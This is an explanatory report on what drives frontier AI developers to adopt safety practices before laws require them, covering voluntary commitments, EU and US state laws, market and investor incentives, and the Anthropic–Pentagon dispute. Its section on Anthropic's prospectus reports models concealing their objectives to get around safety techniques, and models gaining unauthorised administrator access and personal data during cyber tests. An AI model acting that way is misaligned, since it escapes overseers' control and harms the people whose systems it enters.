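# What drives AI developers to adopt safety practices before any regulator requires them

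## What developers adopted before the law required it, and why motives are hard to read

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Between 2023 and 2025, most of them adopted safety practices that no law yet required. They tested models for dangerous abilities, published policies on when a model would be too risky to release, and let outsiders examine some models before launch. Why they did so is disputed. The answer matters to anyone who wants the practices to spread or survive, because a developer may drop a practice once its reason for adopting it is gone, whether that was customer demand or the threat of a law.

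Voluntary adoption here means taking up a safety practice when and where no law in force requires it, whatever the motive. A company that acts only because it fears next year's law still acts voluntarily under this definition.

### The practices

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, largely by red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful, such as give instructions for making a pathogen or write a working cyberattack. They publish safety frameworks, which are company policies stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. With a major release they usually publish a model report, often called a system card, that describes the tests they ran, the results and the model's known limits. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the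 developer's safeguards.

Developers also let outside evaluators in, from hired specialists to government institutes. The strictest version is a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a developer's safety claims with access to the evidence. Finally, developers work on alignment, which means trying to make a model pursue the aims they intend, or finding out whether it does.

### From promises to statutes

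In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden White House. These *Voluntary AI Commitments* covered most of the practices above: internal and external red-teaming, protection of unreleased weights, public reports on significant new models, and safety research, including research on how models reach their decisions. The signatories intended the promises to hold only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, and found public evidence for only about half of what the average signatory had promised.

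Safety frameworks came next. The UK government wanted developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

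Later in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations, including xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish frameworks of their own before the next summit, in France. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. At the time of the Seoul summit, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, could find only the three existing frameworks with the main elements of such a policy. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all produced frameworks around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, as Wildeford reported from the city in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

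The European Union was the first to impose binding law on the most capable models. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to test their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission gained enforcement powers a year later, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Most providers follow a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out when the code appeared that providers must obey the Act whether or not they sign it.

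California was the first American state to follow. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, 2025). Since 1 January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a set computing threshold have had to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law made an existing industry practice compulsory. The Legislature found that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" such frameworks as industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

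New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). It adds registration with the state and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. Dougherty (2026) describes it as part of a push by the states to build a national framework in the absence of federal rules (*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A White House accord with developers followed in September 2026.

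The practices therefore stopped being voluntary at different times, and in some places have not stopped.

| Practice | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Voluntary until August 2025 | Voluntary until January 2026 in California, where large developers must now publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Safety framework | Voluntary until August 2025; now a duty for signatories of the code, while other providers may show compliance by other means | Voluntary until January 2026 in California and January 2027 in New York |
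| Published model report | Signatories must write one, but need publish a summary only in limited cases | Voluntary until January 2026 in California |
| Protection of weights | Voluntary until August 2025 | Voluntary until January 2026 in California, where large developers must now publish and follow their security practices |
| Outside evaluation | Voluntary until August 2025; now a duty for signatories, with exemptions | Still voluntary in California, which requires only a description; Illinois will require audits |
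| Alignment research | Still voluntary | Still voluntary |

The law can require very little outside evaluation. A large developer in California must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they took part in assessing each new model. As the text reads, a developer that used none could disclose that and comply. The European code is stricter. Its signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to the entry on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in Kris Yotam's wiki. Illinois goes furthest and requires a yearly independent audit of safety practices, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). The first audits are due in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois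 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws requires alignment research, but two address related risks. Signatories of the European code must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the frameworks California requires must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight while the developer uses it internally.

The dates in the table don't cleanly separate voluntary adoption from preparation for the law. A framework that came out in Paris in February 2025 was voluntary under the definition, but the EU had published its Act in July 2024, so the framework was also useful preparation for a duty six months away. Size limits matter too, because publishing a framework is still voluntary for a Californian developer with revenue of $400 million.

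### Why a profit-seeking firm may do too little

Suppose a dye works could fit a filter for $1 million a year, and that without the filter its waste ruins $3 million worth of crops downstream. The filter would prevent more damage than it costs. But neither the owners nor their customers, who want cheap cloth, pay for the ruined crops, so a firm that looks only to profit leaves the filter out. Economists call the farmers' loss an externality, meaning a harm to people outside the transaction that neither buyer nor seller pays for.

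The worst harms that people fear from AI would fall mostly on strangers to both the developer and its customers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. An accounting firm that subscribes to a chatbot gains almost nothing from a test of whether the same model can help a stranger culture a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay extra for one.

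The gap between a developer's commercial interest and the public's interest in safety varies by practice. A developer whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable asset, and the White House text accordingly asked signatories to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". A model that invents figures annoys paying customers, which gives its developer a commercial reason to fix the problem. The profit motive is weakest for testing models for weapons-related knowledge and for much alignment research, because these protect people who will never be customers.

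Something has to carry part of the outside harm back to the developer if it is to take more care than its own balance sheet suggests. Five sources of pressure, or levers, could do that:

- Customers can refuse to buy from a developer that cannot show its models are safe.
- Investors can withhold money, or ask a higher price for it, if they think a disaster or scandal would wipe out their stake.
- Liability and insurance can put a price on harm, since courts can make a developer pay for damage it causes and insurers can charge a careless one more.
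- Founders and staff can insist on precautions out of conviction, and researchers who are hard to replace can leave if they do not get them.
- Expected regulation can lead a developer to adopt a practice early, either to be ready for a law or to make that law less likely, weaker or more favourable.

### The same act, several motives

If a developer delays a launch for two weeks to test whether its new model gives useful help with nerve agents, any of five motives could explain the delay. Its sales staff can show the result to a nervous customer, such as a bank. Its investors worry less about a scandal. Its lawyers gain a record of reasonable care, which has some value because, as Wildeford explains, courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do. Its researchers may think that releasing the model untested would be wrong. Its lobbyists can tell a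 legislator that the industry already runs such tests and needs no statute.

A safety policy need not have a single real motive. A company's founder, general counsel and head of sales can back the same policy for different reasons. If either of two pressures would have been enough to produce the policy, removing only one would change nothing, and the question of which one caused it has no good answer. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without a given pressure, though nobody can observe that directly.

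Developers give reasons for their safety practices, but those reasons are limited evidence of their motives. The White House text justifies red-teaming in one sentence as essential to successful products, public confidence and guarding against national security threats, which addresses at least three audiences. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, attributes safety frameworks to risks that conventional risk management may not handle adequately. That may well be true, but the industry would write the same thing if its members had mostly wanted to head off a bill, so the statement does little to show which motive led them to adopt the frameworks.

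An admission against interest, or a document never meant for the public, is better evidence of a developer's motives than its public explanations. California now forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. That should make their accounts of what they do more reliable, but it will do much less to make their accounts of why they do it reliable.

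### Four tests

What developers do is better evidence of their motives than how they explain it. It helps to ask when a practice began, what the developer gave up for it, how companies differed, and whether the practice outlasted the pressure behind it. No single answer is enough to establish the motive in a given case.

Timing is the easiest test to apply. The companies that published frameworks around the Paris summit seem to have been meeting a deadline, since they had promised in Seoul to publish by then. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 is harder to explain that way, because it came out eight months before the Seoul promise and nearly two years before any legal duty. But it also came out just weeks before a summit for which the British government wanted such documents. Companies can also respond to a law they expect long before it exists, so an early start does not prove that regulation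 played no part.

Safety practices that require a real sacrifice reveal more about a developer's motives, because a company could adopt an easy one for any reason. Publishing a policy document takes some staff time. Delaying a release, turning down a contract or giving outsiders an unfinished model means giving up revenue, secrecy or a lead over rivals, so doing so is stronger evidence of either conviction or serious pressure. Promises that are easy to make sometimes require such sacrifices later. Four developers agreed around the 2023 summit to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three had reportedly not given the UK's AI safety institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). However, outsiders rarely know how much a company has given up, and even a large sacrifice can be a commercial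 investment.

Differences between companies help show what motivates them, because some pressures fall on all of them alike. The major developers face the same European law, yet according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code while xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers and found that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public framework for some developers that November. A pressure common to every company cannot by itself explain these differences, so something particular to each must matter, such as its founders, staff,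 customers or finances. It is hard to tell which from a dozen companies that differ in all of these at once.

The most demanding test of a developer's motives is whether a practice lasts after the pressure behind it goes away or a stronger pressure opposes it. Google is an example from outside model safety. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, the company announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. By February 2025 it had withdrawn the pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, as Wildeford recounts. This suggests that the protests had influenced Google more than any settled conviction had, although a company with sincere convictions can also change its mind when circumstances change.

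The test has become harder to run for safety frameworks. Since January 2026, large developers covered by California's law have had to keep a published framework even if their original reasons for having one are gone, so the cleanest evidence comes from 2023 to 2025. The test still works for alignment research, because no statute requires it and a developer that loses interest can cut it.

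## The case that customers pay for safety

Frontier developers sell many of their models to businesses, which build them into their own products and suffer when the models make mistakes. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the customer blames the agency, which may lose the sale, pay compensation or face a fine. The agency therefore has a reason to prefer a model that makes fewer such mistakes, and the developer of that model can charge more. If most buyers have the same preference, developers don't need a law to make them work on safety, because safety helps sell the product.

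Worry about AI's risks also keeps some businesses from buying at all. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, call it a major barrier to adoption, and they use a standard formula to put a price on it:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × standard deviation of the return)

The standard deviation measures how widely results vary around their average. Suppose two models would each earn a company $1 million a year on average, but because of mistakes, the standard deviation is $400,000 for one and only $100,000 for the other. A company with a risk aversion of 0.5 subtracts half the standard deviation from the average, so it values the erratic model at $800,000 and the steady one at $950,000. It would pay up to $150,000 a year more for the steady model.

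The formula includes only the buyer's own returns, so it leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately adds it. Tomei and colleagues also expect buyers to become less risk-averse when enthusiasm for AI surges, so demand for safety may be weakest when businesses are adopting models fastest.

### Tsoy's model of a provider and its customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety this kind of demand would produce. One provider sells access to an AI system to several competing firms, such as rival travel agencies. The AI makes the firms' work cheaper but causes occasional accidents, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice. In the basic version only the firms pay for accidents. Everyone maximises profit:

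- Provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the AI − its safety spending
- Each firm's profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − its own safety spending

Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety, for example on data that train the AI to avoid toxic replies.
2. The provider bargains with each firm separately over the access fee. The two sides split the gain that the firm makes by using the AI, and the provider's share depends on its bargaining power.
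3. Each firm chooses how much safety work to add, for example by training the AI further on its own private data.
4. The firms compete by deciding how much to produce.

The provider pays nothing for accidents but has a reason to prevent them, because a safer AI is worth more to the firms and the provider gets part of that extra value when it negotiates fees.

Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit of output as a + b/Nᵝ, where a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is how much poor safety costs the firm, N is the total safety work behind the firm's version of the AI, and β is how fast extra work lowers the cost. The provider's data add less to N than the firm's own data, which fit its business better, but the provider's work adds to every firm's N at once.

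Suppose an agency's yearly accident costs are $4 million divided by N, the number of units of safety work done on its chatbot, and each unit costs the agency $10,000. The agency does best with 20 units, which cost $200,000 and leave $200,000 in accident costs. If the provider has already supplied the equivalent of five units, the agency buys only 15. The provider's first 20 units therefore save the agency money without making its chatbot safer, and only units beyond those reduce accidents.

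### Competing buyers spend more, and the provider may spend too little

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally do more safety work than would maximise their industry's total profit. A firm that cuts its accident costs can sell more cheaply and take customers from its rivals. The firm gains from this, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch between firms. With ten firms, β equal to 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm does twice as much safety work as would be best for the industry's profits.

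That doesn't mean the firms do more on safety than is good for the public. Industry profit leaves out any harm to the people who use the chatbot, and so does Tsoy's wider measure of market welfare, which adds what consumers gain from their purchases. Competition can also discourage spending on safety, because each firm earns less as more enter the market.

A provider may not invest in safety even when the work would save its customers more than it costs. Suppose a provider could spend $10 million on a safety project that would save each of its 100 customers $200,000, the amount the agency above was spending on its own safety work. The customers would gain $20 million in total, twice the cost of the project. But if the provider could capture only 40% of that gain through higher fees, it would earn $8 million and lose $2 million, so it would not invest. To break even, it would need to capture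 half of the gain, or have 125 customers and still capture 40%.

The customers could solve the problem by paying $100,000 each in advance, which would leave each of them $100,000 better off. But each would do better still if the other 99 paid and it didn't. In Tsoy's model, the provider also spends its money before it negotiates, so it can't use the cost as leverage. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. A legal minimum would never lower safety spending in this model, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

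The provider's return also depends on how it charges. In the example, a provider with 40% bargaining power earns the full $8 million only if customers pay a flat subscription. Many developers instead charge businesses by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. This fee raises a customer's cost for every extra sale, so customers use the AI less. If the 100 customers compete in one market with products halfway between unrelated and identical, the provider's return under per-token pricing falls to about $6 million.

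In the example, the failure to invest wastes money but makes no one less safe, because customers do the work themselves for $20 million instead of $10 million. The result is worse when customers can't do the work. An agency can train a chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it lacks the staff and access to find out whether a frontier model hides its aims from its developer.

The provider does not always underinvest. Fierce competition makes safety more valuable to the firms, so the provider can charge more for it, and in some markets this could make up for the share it fails to capture. Tsoy also argues that rival providers would lower fees but leave safety spending unchanged, as long as switching providers is costly for firms. Without switching costs, the providers would compete away their profits and leave the market.

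Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. The accidents in the model are frequent enough for their number to fall smoothly as training data accumulate, and they cost the firm that uses the AI. The term b leaves out most harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a pathogen. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety work never makes the AI less useful to the firm that pays for it. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that learns to stop inventing refund rules, but it fails when a safeguard stops customers from doing something they want to do.

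### What buyers ask suppliers to prove

Buyers can reward a safer supplier only if they can recognise one, and they can't see how a developer trained its model. Large organisations deal with this partly through procurement, when they choose suppliers and set contract terms. They send would-be suppliers security questionnaires about how they protect data, who can access it and what they would do after a breach. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, an outside auditor can certify that a company has a system for assessing and handling the risks of its AI. Tomei and colleagues argue that audits help buyers recognise safer suppliers by replacing the supplier's word with a third party's check.

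Buyers use questionnaires and certificates to protect their own interests, which limits how much these tools protect everyone else. A questionnaire about data protection gives a developer a reason to secure its systems, which may also help protect its model weights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, but it does not establish that a particular model would refuse to help someone build a weapon.

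Contract terms are better evidence that buyers care, because they cost the supplier something. Tomei and colleagues report that AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up sales. But an indemnity pays for harm after it happens and doesn't necessarily prevent it. In one extension of Tsoy's model, moving existing accident costs from the firms to the provider leaves safety spending unchanged, because the provider raises its fees to match.

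The American military required much more than a questionnaire before it relied on Claude, Anthropic's model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an 18-month vetting process that ended with a Top Secret security clearance for the company. Before anyone may use a new Anthropic model in operations, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people.

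None of this shows how much more a buyer will pay for a safer model. Measuring that cleanly would require two models that differ only in safety, but the models on sale also differ in capability, speed and price. A buyer who says in a survey that safety matters may still buy the more capable model.

### The Pentagon dispute

The customer that tested Claude so thoroughly is also the main counterexample. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military do more than ordinary customers could, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

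In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

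On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that plenty of other vendors had never raised such concerns. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a "supply-chain risk" and cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

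Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the same time. Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published.

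Congress created the supply-chain power in 2010 so that the Pentagon could exclude suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage its most sensitive systems. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) suspended the measures on 26 March, it noted that the government had never before used the power against an American company. Hegseth's ban reached far beyond the Pentagon's sensitive systems. The court pointed out that, under the ban, a firm using Claude to run its customer-service chatbot could no longer have been a defence contractor.

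Anthropic had to sue in two places because the Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the 2010 law. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, but argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's statements in the press. The ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that a senior official said a week later that the company was still a designated risk.

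On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk covered by that law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority deferred to the Secretary, whose job it was to weigh the risks of a new technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed that AI models are unpredictable. But every frontier model is unpredictable in that sense, so this alone can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

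Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. MeriTalk reported that by June, while the case was still pending, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers and intended to finish by 30 September.

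### What the Pentagon was punishing

The Pentagon's defenders say it could not accept a supplier's terms. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. Any buyer might worry that a tool it depends on will come with unwelcome conditions at a bad moment. Ordinary safeguards can cause the same problem. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix this.

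On this reading, customer pressure worked against safety. Anthropic kept a safeguard and lost the Pentagon, a customer with a contract worth up to $200 million, and a rival took on the work. This happened because a customer will pay for safety that protects it from its own chatbot's mistakes, but a ban on mass surveillance protects the people the customer might watch. The ban on autonomous weapons was partly about quality, since Amodei thought Claude would make grave errors, but the Pentagon wanted to judge that for itself.

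The court record complicates this reading. The Pentagon had accepted these limits for nearly two years, during which it cleared Anthropic for classified work and praised Claude's performance. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the official negotiating for the Pentagon emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the Pentagon would plausibly have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing Anthropic. If so, the government punished the company for arguing publicly, and the limits themselves were still negotiable.

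The government's later behaviour also suggests that, as a buyer, it values capability more than safety or loyalty. In April, while the dispute was in court, officials from several agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it.

### How other customers reacted

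More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm about the government's measures, and defence contractors began to review their reliance on Claude. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The enquiries and the lost work had already happened, but the revenue figures are forecasts the company made while asking a court for protection.

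The March injunction reduced fears that Anthropic would become "an industry pariah" and lose customers outside defence, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. The September ruling revived the uncertainty, and CCIA, a technology trade association, called the decision troubling for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic has since warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

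The customers who contacted Anthropic feared what might happen to them for dealing with it. They would have had the same fear if the government had blacklisted the company over a tax dispute, so their reaction is poor evidence of whether they valued its limits on surveillance and weapons. It is better evidence of how much one customer can influence others. An ordinary buyer that dislikes a safeguard can only take its own money elsewhere, but the federal government could threaten the business of every contractor that stayed with Anthropic. A developer considering similar limits now has to weigh the risk of losing both the government's contract and other customers that want to protect their own government contracts.

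## The case that investors demand safety

Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026, the month of the Pentagon's ultimatum, and $81 billion more in November by selling shares to the public. Frontier developers need sums like these to pay for chips and data centres, so investors could make safety a condition of funding them.

Investors have a broader financial reason than customers to care about AI safety. A travel agency worries about its own chatbot's mistakes, but a shareholder in the developer loses money from anything that damages the company, including harm to third parties that leads to lawsuits, bans or lost sales.

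Funds that own shares in nearly every company have a further reason to demand safety, because they also lose money when an AI developer harms the other companies they own. Suppose a developer could add $10 billion to its value by launching a model three months early, but the launch carries a 5% chance of enabling cyberattacks that would cost other companies $400 billion. The expected damage is $20 billion. Someone who owns 1% of the developer and nothing else gains $100 million from the early launch. A pension fund that owns 1% of every company gains the same $100 million but can expect to lose $200 million on its other shares, so it should want the developer to wait.

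Many funds are in roughly that position. Seven companies heavily involved in AI, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, a standard basket of shares from rich countries, as Caldecott points out in *What do investors believe about AI?* (2026). The argument only works, though, if the harm falls on companies the fund owns and the fund can do something about it. An investor has five ways to act:

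- Before a deal, it can check how the developer handles risk and walk away if it dislikes the answer. These checks are called due diligence.
- In the deal itself, it can ask for contract terms, such as a duty to keep a safety framework, or for a seat on the board.
- When a company first sells shares to the public, the law makes it describe the risks to buyers, who can then refuse to buy.
- Once they own shares, investors can put proposals to the annual meeting and vote on them and on directors.
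- After an incident they can sell, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money.

### What venture investors say about due diligence

The best evidence on due diligence comes from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. Reframe Venture, which offers venture funds training on responsible AI, surveyed 56 venture investors with Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC between September 2025 and February 2026. They also interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners (the pension funds and other institutions whose money venture funds invest). *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of those surveyed believed companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Among investors with more than five years' experience, 83% believed this.

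Far fewer had turned this belief into a way of choosing companies. Only 14%, or about eight people, rated their firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, and 27% thought they had enough in-house expertise, while 74% felt confident about broader environmental, social and governance questions. Oliver Nixon, who led the research, reports these figures in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Nixon also reports that limited partners in the United States have begun asking venture funds directly about AI risk, and that about half of the respondents expected the subject to come up when they next raised money.

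The survey is weak evidence about the people who fund frontier developers. Investors chose whether to answer, and those who already cared about responsible AI had more reason to do so. The organisers had been running events on the subject with more than 200 funds, and they publish a due diligence toolkit, so a finding of strong interest suits them. "Responsible AI" is also a broad term that includes reliable products and careful handling of data, which help a start-up sell to large companies. An investor could sincerely believe that responsible AI is profitable without ever asking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

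Venture funds also mostly back start-ups, many of which build on someone else's model. Anthropic raises tens of billions of dollars at a time, and its backers include Amazon and Google, which also do business with it. Losing a venture fund's support may put a start-up out of business, but it would hardly affect a frontier developer. Investors' unflattering answers are easier to believe than their optimistic ones, because even those interested enough to take part admitted they could not assess the risk.

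### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

A company that sells shares to the public must first publish a prospectus, and buyers can sue the company if it misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore a better guide than a survey to what a frontier developer thinks investors need to know.

Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to describe risks. That section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Other companies also write long risk sections, so the length means less than it seems to. The quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words about its risks, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) that companies commonly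 disclose sprawling lists of risks.

Anthropic gave investors some unusual warnings. It said advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Nolan reported that the models also do a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic added that insurers might be unable to cover the worst case.

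Some of the warnings described incidents that had already happened. Four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

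Anthropic also presented safety as a reason to buy its shares. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders called the company "deeply values-driven" and said they had started it largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as, in some ways, the company's main selling point, and notes that it courts business customers by stressing safety. On this account, investors value safety because customers pay for it, so they have no more reason than customers do to pay for precautions that protect only strangers.

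The prospectus also gives reasons why safety might lose priority. Anthropic told buyers that its success depends in large part on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safeguards. Its computing commitments, which Mills puts at $750 billion, also make caution more expensive. Some require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A developer with these fixed payments loses more by holding back a model than one that pays only for the computing it uses.

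Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who follows AI safety, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, but said it would not slow the development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry did the same. It also said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. If share buyers paid extra for caution, Anthropic would have had good reason to advertise how much profit it was ready to give up. Mowshowitz's reading suggests that the company expected this to put them off, although lawyers also prefer vague promises because a company can't easily break them.

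### Who has the votes

Anthropic's new shareholders could not force it to be more careful even if they all wanted to. The company issued five classes of share, and only one was for sale:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the co-founders' own holdings | Never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
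| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic told Class A buyers that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. Their votes matter only if most of the co-founders fail to agree, in which case the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

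The arrangement also leaves Amazon and Google, two of the company's most important backers, without a vote. They may still have influence as business partners, but they can't elect a director who would insist on more testing.

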